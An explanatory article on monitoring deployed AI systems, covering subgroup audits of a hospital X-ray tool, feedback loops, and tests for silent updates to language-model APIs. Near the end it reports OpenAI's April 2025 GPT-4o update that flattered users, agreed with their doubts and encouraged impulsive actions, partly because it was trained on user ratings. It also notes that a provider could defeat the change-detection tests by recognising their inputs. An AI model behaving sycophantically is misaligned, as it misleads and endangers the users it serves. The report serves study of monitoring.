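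People also misread what the search finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model was failing. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on other photographs that matched it was at least 20 points below its usual level.

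| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another search method | 49% |
| Random selection of the model's errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random selection. Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice matched the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as for the two search methods overall. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

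Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose a search on the X-ray tool returns 20 missed scans, and 16 of them show a chest drain. The search may have left out hundreds of scans with drains that the tool read correctly, so these 16 don't show that drains confuse the tool.

To check, the hospital should collect a fresh sample from all scans with drains, regardless of the tool's output, and measure sensitivity on those. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes software for this step, which tries to find every example that fits a given description. Using fresh cases also removes much of the multiple-testing problem. If a search of thousands of possible groups in one half of the data yields three candidates, the hospital has to correct for only three tests in the other half.

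### When a group has few cases

The simplest remedy is to label more cases from the small group. If the hospital can afford expert labels for 1,000 scans a month, a random sample will include about 70 portable scans, of which 3.5 show disease. If it instead takes 500 portable scans and 500 others, it gets 25 diseased portable cases a month and can detect the fall in under three months instead of twenty. The price is a less precise overall figure, whose margin of error for one month grows from about 9 points to 11. (The hospital also has to weight the results, as with any uneven audit sample.)

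A hierarchical model makes better use of the cases there are. It treats the groups as related and pulls each group's result towards the overall average, more strongly when the group is small. In a simple version,

estimate = (m · overall rate + number flagged) / (m + number of diseased cases)

where m says how many cases the overall rate is worth. Software estimates m from the data, and it is large when groups usually resemble one another. Say m is 20 and the overall rate is 90%. If the tool flags 5 of a small clinic's 8 diseased scans, the raw sensitivity is 63%, but the estimate is 23/28, or 82%. If it flags 50 of 80, the estimate drops to 68%.

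This prevents a few unlucky cases from causing an alarm, but it can also hide the harm the hospital is looking for. If the tool really does find only 63% of disease at that clinic, the first estimate is far too high. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing from other sources "without erasing rare groups" among the field's open problems. Without borrowing, though, there is often no usable estimate. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two clinical models and found that only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients, and that confidence intervals for groups of fewer than about 100 tended to be too narrow. A hospital that borrows data in this way should show the raw counts next to the estimates.

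Hospitals can also combine their cases. If six hospitals like this one each label a tenth of their scans, they collect 21 diseased portable cases a month and need a little over three months to reach 69. This works only if the hospitals share the problem. If the fault affects only one hospital's portable machines, the pooled sensitivity falls only to 88.3%, so the problem is again hidden in the average.

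Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing scans. In a federated system, each hospital analyses its scans on its own computers and shares only totals. Luis and colleagues built FAMOS, a federated monitoring platform, and tested it at two British hospital groups, using 898 stored X-rays from one and 564 from the other. The technology worked, and results appeared on a central dashboard about 20 seconds after an X-ray entered the system.

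The study provides much less information about small groups. The researchers aimed for 400 X-rays from each of several categories, such as men, women, inpatients and outpatients. That is enough to estimate a percentage of all X-rays in a category to within five points. But at 5% prevalence, 400 X-rays contain only 20 diseased cases, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points on a sensitivity of 90%. The second site had only 564 X-rays, too few to include 400 of each sex.

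Its results on readers show how pooling data from different sites can mislead. Agreement with the AI tools rose only at the second site, where trainee radiologists fitted the readings around their other duties. It stayed level at the first, where experienced radiographers read the scans in dedicated sessions, so an average over both sites would not have described either one accurately.

For the rarest situations, the hospital can build a test from a single incident. If the tool misses a collapsed lung next to a chest drain, engineers can collect every archived scan with a drain, have experts label them, and run them through the current system and each new version. Waymo seems to have done something similar in December 2025, when it collected data on Austin's school buses, according to The Texas Tribune. Such a test shows how the system handles a known problem, but not how often that problem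 comes up. It also needs many variations of the incident, because even 300 successes without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on cases like these is below about 1%.

### A group that did not exist at launch

When the hospital opens a children's clinic, it has no earlier results for children to use as a baseline. The tool may do badly on children from the first day, and a monitor that checks for a drop in performance can't detect that.

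The hospital therefore has to notice that the group is new. A clinic code or scanner model that has never appeared in the log is an obvious sign, and checking for one costs almost nothing. Novelty detection looks for less obvious signs by measuring how far each case lies from the baseline cases. FAMOS includes a method that could do this. It turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, reduced the list to 27 independent components, and added up the squares:

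T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²

Each z is the number of standard deviations between the X-ray and the average on one component. A typical X-ray scores about 27, and the researchers' cutoff was 53. A hospital could set its cutoff using baseline scans and apply it to new ones. If 5% of baseline scans exceed the cutoff but 30 of the first 50 scans from a new clinic do, the clinic's patients or equipment clearly differ from the baseline.

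The tool can be right about a scan with a high score and wrong about one with a low score. For example, the method would probably miss patients who look ordinary on an X-ray but have a disease the tool never learned. Looking for unusual scans that come from the same place is also more informative than counting all unusual scans together, because a new clinic might add only a few a week.

Once the hospital knows about the new group, it can extend the tool to that group in stages, starting with a silent trial to collect cases for a new acceptance test. If the tool's true sensitivity in children is 90%, the hospital needs about 83 diseased children to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 80%. A clinic that takes 400 scans a month, 5% of them from diseased children, would need just over four months. If the tool passes and its approval covers children, the hospital can use it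 first at one clinic, with a radiologist re-reading all unflagged scans, and then more widely. The test results and the data from the first weeks of use become the baseline for children.

A company can also withdraw a system from situations it handles badly. According to a recall notice NHTSA published in 2026, Waymo's cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had no complete fix, so by 20 April it had restricted where and when its cars drove in bad weather. It also restricted freeway driving when it turned out that the cars could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, according to another NHTSA notice. Such limits are much easier to apply if the company has recorded the conditions in which its system works well.

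### Sensitive attributes

To find out whether a tool is failing patients of a particular race, religion or income, a hospital has to know which patients belong to that group. A leak of this information could expose patients to discrimination, and some may avoid care if they don't trust the hospital with it. Patients in small groups are also the easiest to identify. But if the hospital doesn't collect the information, the tool could harm one group for years and nobody would be able to show it.

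Developers publish little demographic information. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US, which found that fewer than 4% reported on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors and fewer than 19% on age groups. Monitoring after launch is also inconsistent. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). Some described tracking performance by race and gender, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured programme, and participants called the ideal procedures "pie in the sky".

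Owens and colleagues also describe an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were, which cut the number of Black patients who qualified by more than half. Comparing its predictions with actual costs might have suggested that it was working well. Investigators needed data on patients' race and a better measure of illness to reveal the harm.

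Proxies for the attribute itself can make a performance gap look smaller than it is, because they put some patients in the wrong group. A hospital might guess a patient's group from their neighbourhood, for example. Suppose the tool's sensitivity is 80% for one group and 90% for everyone else. If 30% of the patients the hospital assigns to the group don't belong to it, and 5% of the others do, the measured rates will be 83% and 89.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5, and the hospital needs more than twice as many cases to detect it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes using proxies that people can interpret, so that auditors can at least see what defines each group. Slice discovery needs no attributes at all, but the groups it finds may not match the ones the hospital has a duty to protect.

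A compromise is to ask a sample of patients to volunteer the information, store it apart from the main log, and let a small audit team link the two only to calculate error rates. This limits the damage from a leak, but patients who decline may differ from those who agree.

Even with good data, it isn't always clear which group is worse off. In the heart study, the model found 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but it raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 89% compared with 94%. If a missed diagnosis does more harm than an unnecessary scan, the model may have served Black patients better, even though it was less accurate for them. The hospital should decide which errors matter most before it compares the groups. It should also look for other explanations before attributing a difference to a characteristic such as race or sex. Bissoto and colleagues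 note that apparent differences between the sexes on chest X-rays often come from tubes and other devices that are more common in one sex, and a hospital can record those without asking patients anything.

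## When the system changes the outcomes it is judged by

Comparing error rates between periods or groups assumes that the system does not influence the labels. This assumption fails when a system predicts an event and staff act on the prediction to try to prevent it. Their action changes the outcome, and the hospital records the changed outcome as the label.

Suppose the hospital also has an alarm that warns staff when a ward patient is likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients a month, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alarm flags 90 of them, and also 90 patients who would have been fine. Staff give extra treatment to everyone it flags, and this prevents deterioration in half of the 90 who would otherwise have deteriorated.

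| | If nobody acted on the alarm | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 90 | 45 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged and did not deteriorate | 90 | 135 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 82% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 25% |

The records contain 55 deteriorations, of which the alarm flagged 45, so its measured sensitivity is 82%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. Another 45 flagged patients did not deteriorate because they were treated, and they count as false alarms.

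If the true sensitivity is s and treatment prevents a share e of the deteriorations among flagged patients, then

measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (1 − s · e)

Better treatment therefore makes the alarm look worse. If treatment saved 80% of these patients instead of half, the measured sensitivity would be 64%. If staff stopped responding to the alarm, measured sensitivity would rise to 90%, and the alarm would seem to have improved even though it no longer helped patients.

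### When staff follow the tool

The opposite error occurs when the tool's output influences the people who supply the labels. Radiologists who skim unflagged scans make the X-ray tool look better than it is, as in the earlier audit, and they can also hide a real decline. The gateway fault cut the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 82%, so it missed 90 diseased scans instead of 50. Suppose the radiologists had started to skim at that point and still spotted only 45 of the missed scans. Nobody would have found the disease in the other 45 patients, so their scans would not have counted as misses. The tool's sensitivity, measured against the radiologists' reports, would have fallen only from 91% to 90% (410/455).

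Rotalinti and colleagues list unconscious bias as one reason labels drift away from the truth. Asking several radiologists to label each scan may not help if they have all seen the same flag.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If doctors believe the prediction and offer palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will look correct in the records.

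### Retraining on the altered records

Hospitals may retrain a model on recent data when its performance drops, but this can make the model worse if the model has influenced those data. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the problem using the records of 130,000 patients. In one experiment, they split intensive care records from a Boston hospital into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. For 5% of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if a doctor had acted on the prediction and saved the patient. They then retrained the model, with the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths.

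After one retraining, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk because some patients who looked very ill had survived. Neither leaving out the patients whose care the model had changed nor adding a variable to mark them restored specificity.

This is a large effect for so few changed labels, and part of it may come from another assumption. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them as safe. If 10% of patients die, the simulated treatment saves four or five patients in every 1,000, and the simulated neglect causes about four deaths. Because these deaths occur among patients with low scores, engineers have to lower the threshold to keep catching 90% of deaths, which flags more survivors. The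 result doesn't isolate the effect of successful treatment.

Using one model can also make another less accurate. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of an alarm for acute kidney injury, a condition that can lead to death, and then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. These losses are relative, so a fall from 63% to 58% counts as 8%. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients the predictions affected. A log of what staff did with each output makes this possible.

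Adam and colleagues simulated self-fulfilling predictions using data on 31,269 intensive care patients. They started with a false positive rate of 20% and assumed that doctors trusted the model completely, so every patient wrongly predicted to die did die. The false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates while the AUROC stayed level, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the rise. Complete trust is a worst case, and the increase was much smaller when doctors were sceptical. Deciding whether to update a model is still difficult, however. In another of their experiments, yearly updates worked much better than no updates when the model had no influence on outcomes, but worse when it did.

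### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome performative. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, trace the term to work by Juan Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, which gave such loops a general theory. The earlier formula for expected loss treated the distribution of cases, P, as independent of the model f. In performative prediction, P depends on f:

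R(f) = Σ P_f(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Replacing the model now changes both the predictions and the outcomes against which the hospital judges them.

Suppose 50% of a group of patients would deteriorate without treatment, doctors treat a share of them equal to the model's score q, and treatment halves a patient's risk. The share who deteriorate is then 0.5 − 0.25q. If the score is 0.50, 37.5% deteriorate, so engineers retrain the model to give 0.375. Doctors now treat fewer of these patients, and about 41% deteriorate. Further retraining brings the score to 0.40, where it stays. At that point the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, a condition known as performative stability.

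Retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, mainly that outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. Suppose instead that doctors treat everyone with a score above 0.30 and nobody else. If the model gives a group of patients a score of 0.50, doctors treat them all and 25% deteriorate. The retrained model then gives the group 0.25, so doctors treat nobody and 50% deteriorate. The next version gives 0.50 again, and the cycle repeats.

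Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable model can have a much higher expected loss than the best available one. Even a low loss doesn't guarantee that patients do well. With the stable score of 0.40, 40% of the group deteriorate, whereas treating everyone would reduce this to 25%. A model that predicted death for every patient would make no errors if doctors responded by withdrawing treatment and all the patients died.

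### Withholding or delaying the output

The most direct remedy is to hide the alarm's output for a random sample of patients, say one in ten, while the alarm keeps running as it would in a silent trial. These patients receive the usual care, uninfluenced by the alarm, so the hospital can use their outcomes to measure its sensitivity, predictive value and calibration. It can also compare them with the other patients to find out whether showing the alarm prevents deterioration. Doctors will still treat some of the hidden group on their own initiative, so the performance figures describe the alarm under usual care, not without treatment.

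Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive the smallest number of cases per group needed to detect that predictions affect outcomes. If the event occurs at rates α₀ and α₁ in the two groups, and the test uses the 5% level, the number is

N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The formula is for experiments that assign predictions at random, which on a ward would mean raising alarms about patients who are well, but it also applies to hiding real alarms. Of the patients the alarm flags, 50% deteriorate if staff don't see it and 25% if they do, so N is 29 patients per group. That gives only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance takes about 58 per group. If the alarm reduced the rate only from 50% to 45%, N would be 766, and for a reduction to 49% it would be over 19,000, so most hospitals couldn't detect an effect that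 small.

For the X-ray tool, delaying the flag may be enough. The hospital can leave a random sample of scans in their order of arrival and show the flag only after the radiologist has recorded a reading. Alternatively, a second reader who hasn't seen the output can read the scans later, as in the audit samples described earlier. Both methods give labels that the tool hasn't influenced, and they work because the disease is visible on the scan whatever the tool's output. Neither method can show whether a patient on the ward would have deteriorated without treatment.

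### Staggered roll-out

A hospital can also introduce the alarm one ward at a time, in random order. Suppose deteriorations fall from 100 a month to 70 in the first wards, and from 100 to 85 in similar wards that don't have the alarm yet. The alarm probably prevented about 15 a month, and something else, such as a mild winter, explains the other 15. If the hospital only compared the first wards before and after, it would wrongly attribute all 30 to the alarm. Fosset and colleagues note that tracking patients' outcomes without a comparison group can't show whether the tool caused a change.

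If the waiting wards run the alarm as a silent trial, the hospital can also measure the alarm's sensitivity there. The method stops working when the last ward gets the alarm, so it can't detect a decline two years later. Fosset and colleagues suggest running another staggered trial when a hospital corrects a model whose decline may have affected patients.

### Adjusting for recorded treatment

If the hospital can't randomise treatment, it can learn from the patients whom doctors chose not to treat. Suppose doctors treat 80% of the flagged patients and none of the others. Of the 36 untreated flagged patients, 18 deteriorate, as do 10 unflagged patients. Counting only untreated patients gives a sensitivity of 18/28, or 64%. Inverse propensity weighting divides each untreated patient's count by the probability that a similar patient would go untreated. For flagged patients that probability is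 20%, so each one counts as five. The 18 become 90, giving the correct sensitivity of 90/100, or 90%.

The estimate is correct only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors left some patients untreated because those patients looked well, perhaps only 9 of the 36 would deteriorate, and the weighted estimate would be 45/55, or 82%. The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If doctors treated 99% of flagged patients, each untreated patient would count as 100 patients, and a single deterioration could change the result substantially.

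In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) avoid these weights by using a CUSUM chart to check whether outcomes change over time among untreated patients with the same score. Suppose that 30% of patients with a score of 0.30 would deteriorate without treatment, but only 24% of the untreated ones do, because doctors recognise and treat some of the sickest. If the figure for untreated patients later rises to 34%, the underlying risk has risen by ten points, provided that the doctors' selection still lowers the untreated figure by six points. The method works if the bias from this selection stays constant, or if doctors' choices depend only on recorded information.

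The researchers tried the method on the past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, but the department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The new practice may have changed which patients went untreated, so the alarm justified an investigation but did not prove that the model had become less accurate. In simulations, alarms came much later if doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the risk had changed mainly among those patients, because few of them remained in the data on untreated patients.

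The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues used a simulation to compare six monitors for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could offer patients a follow-up appointment to prevent a return. The monitors checked predictive values for all patients, predictive values for subgroups, or whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup. Each monitor used either ordinary records or data in which chance partly decided who got an appointment.

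A seventh monitor ignored the effect of the appointments. It was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but only because the appointments had already lowered the positive predictive value before the model got worse. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the six that accounted for treatment, those that looked for extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect a decline, and they did about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones. Randomisation sped up detection only when the change affected patients who had appointments, because it put more patients in that group. However, randomisation is most valuable when doctors act on unrecorded information, which the simulation did not include.

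### The ethics of withholding

The main objection to random withholding is that patients may come to harm because nobody saw a warning the hospital already had. If the hospital withholds alarms for a tenth of its patients, it needs about 138 patients in that group who would deteriorate to measure the alarm's sensitivity to within five percentage points. Reaching that number takes 14 months. The hospital would hide the alarm for about 124 of them, including 62 whom treatment could have saved.

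Hiding the alarm from a tenth of patients to get cleaner statistics is easier to justify at launch, when nobody knows whether the alarm helps, than after evidence of a benefit accumulates. The alarm may distract staff or lead to unnecessary treatment, such as the overuse of antibiotics after sepsis alerts. While that doubt lasts, patients without the alarm are not clearly worse off. In their 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues cite research showing that a sepsis alert system called TREWS reduced deaths in hospital. A hospital with such evidence for its own alarm could hardly justify hiding it from some patients.

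Another reply is that an unnoticed decline also harms patients. If the alarm's sensitivity fell to 60%, 30 more patients a month would deteriorate or need rescue without a warning. But the hospital has less harmful ways to check. It can withhold the alarm only until the alarm has shown a benefit, which may take about 58 flagged patients per group, and then rely on adjustment. It can hide only scores near the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, though it then learns nothing about patients with very high scores. Or it can randomly assign patients to the old or new version of the alarm, though this measures only the difference between the versions, not how many patients both miss.

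Adam and colleagues object that doctors would lose trust in a model that gave inconsistent predictions for similar patients, so hospitals would not accept randomisation. They present no data on this, and the objection applies more to random predictions than to hidden ones. Doctors would still need to know that a missing score doesn't mean low risk. For a model that predicts death, showing the score may be more dangerous than hiding it, because a wrong score could persuade doctors to stop treating a patient who would have survived.

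## Detecting changes in language models and agents after release

A hospital can compare the old and new versions of its alarm only if it knows which version is running. Customers who rent a language model over the internet often don't know which version they are using. They send text to an endpoint, an internet address for a particular model, and the provider can change the model at that address without changing the model's name. Most of the drift described so far arose when a fixed model f was given new cases. In a silent update, f itself changes, and the customer may notice only because the answers are different.

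The provider can train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned), or replace it with another. It can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation, or adjust the filters that block certain questions and answers. It can also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, move the model to other hardware, or route some requests to servers with different settings. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's maker blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

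An unchanged language model can give different answers to the same request, so customers can't detect a change by checking whether today's answer matches yesterday's. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each one at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, because they depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

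### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An early attempt to measure such changes shows how easily a change of format can look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a test that asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

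Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 classified nearly 99% of them all as not prime. It would have scored about 2% on a list of only primes and almost 100% on a list with none, so its 51% accuracy is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to reason step by step, accuracy fell only from 60% to 51% between the earlier version and the June one.

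The results for programming are even more sensitive to the method of scoring. The researchers gave GPT-4 50 easy problems and sent its answers straight to a website that runs and tests code. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the website could not run them. After the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. (With 50 problems per version, an 18-point rise is close to the limit of what chance could produce.)

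Whether GPT-4 got worse at programming between March and June 2023 depends on how its answers were used. The June version put formatting marks around its code. A person reading the answer could ignore them, but a program that ran the answer automatically would have failed. A change in format can also make a model appear to improve more than it did. In a question-answering program built on GPT-4, the share of correct answers rose from 1% to 38%, partly because the program could not read the March version's answers even when they were right.

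Many changes also did not show up in average scores. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12% of its answers changed. A tester can run the same version twice to find out how much of such change is random. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the same version gave different answers to 3% to 7% of questions, while the March and June versions gave different answers to 27%.

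OpenAI had released the two versions as separate, dated models, so the study doesn't show that a supposedly fixed version had changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore wrongly cites the fall to 10% as happening without a version change. To find silent updates, testers have to query the same endpoint repeatedly, so the tests need to be cheap.

### Comparing the style of two samples

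One approach is to ignore whether the answers are right and compare how they are written. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, do this in four steps:

1. Ask the model for many short texts, such as 100 made-up reviews of each of 20 kinds of product or service, and repeat this later with the same prompts.
2. Score every text on features such as emotional tone, variety of vocabulary and how often it uses words from certain categories.
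3. For each feature, compare the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.
4. Combine the results, either with the Bonferroni correction or with Fisher's method.

Fisher's method adds up weak evidence from k independent tests with p-values P₁ to Pₖ:

Ψ = −2 · Σ ln Pᵢ

If nothing has changed, Ψ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Suppose three features have p-values of 6%, 8% and 10%. None is significant at the 5% level, but Ψ is 15.3, which gives a combined p-value of about 2%. The calculation overstates the evidence if the features overlap, as two measures of emotional tone would.

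Dima and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3 and found that simple features could distinguish between them. Telling apart models of very different ability is easier than noticing a small update to one of them. The test may be better suited to detecting a subtle attack in which hidden text makes a model's answers slightly more negative overall while each answer still looks normal.

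### Tracking the probability of one token

Generating thousands of texts costs money, and the text itself reveals the model's probabilities only indirectly. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities that come with it, and repeat the request, say ten times.
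3. Do the same later.
4. For each token, average the log probabilities in each period. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
5. Average the absolute differences between the two periods over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i. Suppose one token's average falls from −0.50 to −0.62, so its probability falls from 61% to 54%, and another's average rises from −1.60 to −1.45. S is then 0.135. To test whether S is larger than chance would explain, software shuffles the replies between the two periods, as in the test for maximum mean discrepancy.

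One token is enough because most updates alter weights throughout the model, so they slightly change its response to almost any input. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. The test could detect a single step of further training. It had more trouble with LoRA, a common training method that changes the weights much less.

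### Questions on which the model is nearly undecided

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for the rest, B3IT, that needs only the tokens a model returns.

At temperature zero, a model always picks the token with the highest internal score, so it normally gives the same first token every time. For a few inputs, two tokens are practically tied. Tiny numerical variations on the server then decide between them, and repeated requests give both answers. The researchers call these border inputs. If g is the gap between the scores of tokens A and B, and T is the temperature, the model picks A with probability

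P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose an update moves the gap from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the share of A rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting that reliably would take about 300,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.001, the share rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, so a handful of answers may be enough. If the gap had started at 1, the model would answer A at low temperature both before and after the update, and the test would not detect the change.

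B3IT finds and uses border inputs in three steps:

1. Send many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of those five inputs 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
3. At every later check, send each one three times and compare the answers with the normal mix.

If an input has two equally common answers, three replies will be identical by chance a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening for all five inputs is about 0.1% if the replies are independent.

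The table compares the tests on altered copies of small models. AUROC here is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. The costs are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
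| Comparing samples of text from 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The B3IT figures come from a larger set of altered models, so the comparison is rough. In the B3IT study, a cheaper version of the text comparison reached an AUROC of 0.88 for $67 a year, which is still about 30 times the cost of B3IT. The single-token test's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its clear advantage is its lower price.

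### What the trackers found

In the single-token study, published in December 2025, the team queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints and seven providers. To avoid false alarms, they compared each day's replies with the previous day's and counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so they could have missed a slow change.

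Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and several companies may offer. Each company chooses its own precision, software and hardware, so a model's behaviour can change even though its original weights are public. However, most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so the rates for individual providers are more informative. Fireworks, one of the providers, had nine suspected changes across 14 endpoints in a combined 4.1 years of tracking. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years, when the average rate would have produced about six.

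Only the providers can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The team asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

In a live trial, B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in the public change log of Together AI, which had started sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different Mistral model with 14 billion.

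Both tests check only the first token, so they would miss a change that only makes answers shorter. A provider could also defeat them by recognising the test inputs and returning stored replies. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens, which makes the single-token test more expensive there. B3IT found border inputs at 78% of 131 endpoints. It fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible.

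A detected change also does not necessarily mean that the model's answers have become worse. At one endpoint in the single-token study, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. A test sensitive enough to detect one step of training will also detect many harmless updates, as well as improvements. Customers can best use it to decide when to run a more expensive test of quality.

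### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Providers can miss serious problems when they test a new version before release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

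OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the signals the company had before it released the update. Results from its standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The company gave more weight to the behaviour tests and the A/B test than to the expert testers' impressions, and released the update.

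The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this addition probably made the model more agreeable. If people tend to approve of flattery, a sycophantic model will score well in both training and the A/B test.

The roll-out began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems can now block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, because it had not announced this one beforehand.

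### Anthropic's three serving faults

OpenAI's fault affected every user of the new version and was found within three days. Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in the software and hardware that ran its Claude models, as its *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains. All three occurred in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | From 4 September |
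| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25–26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If it made an affected answer 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong, average accuracy would have fallen by only 0.16 points. Anthropic then changed how it balanced the load between servers, which raised the share of affected requests; it reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The single-token test would probably have missed the fault in its first weeks, because a day's 24 hourly requests had only about an 18% chance of including at least one sent to the wrong server.

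In the token-selection fault, some parts of the calculation used 16-bit precision and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Anthropic corrected this and removed an older workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast method for finding the top tokens. That bug appeared only under some combinations of server load and model settings, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

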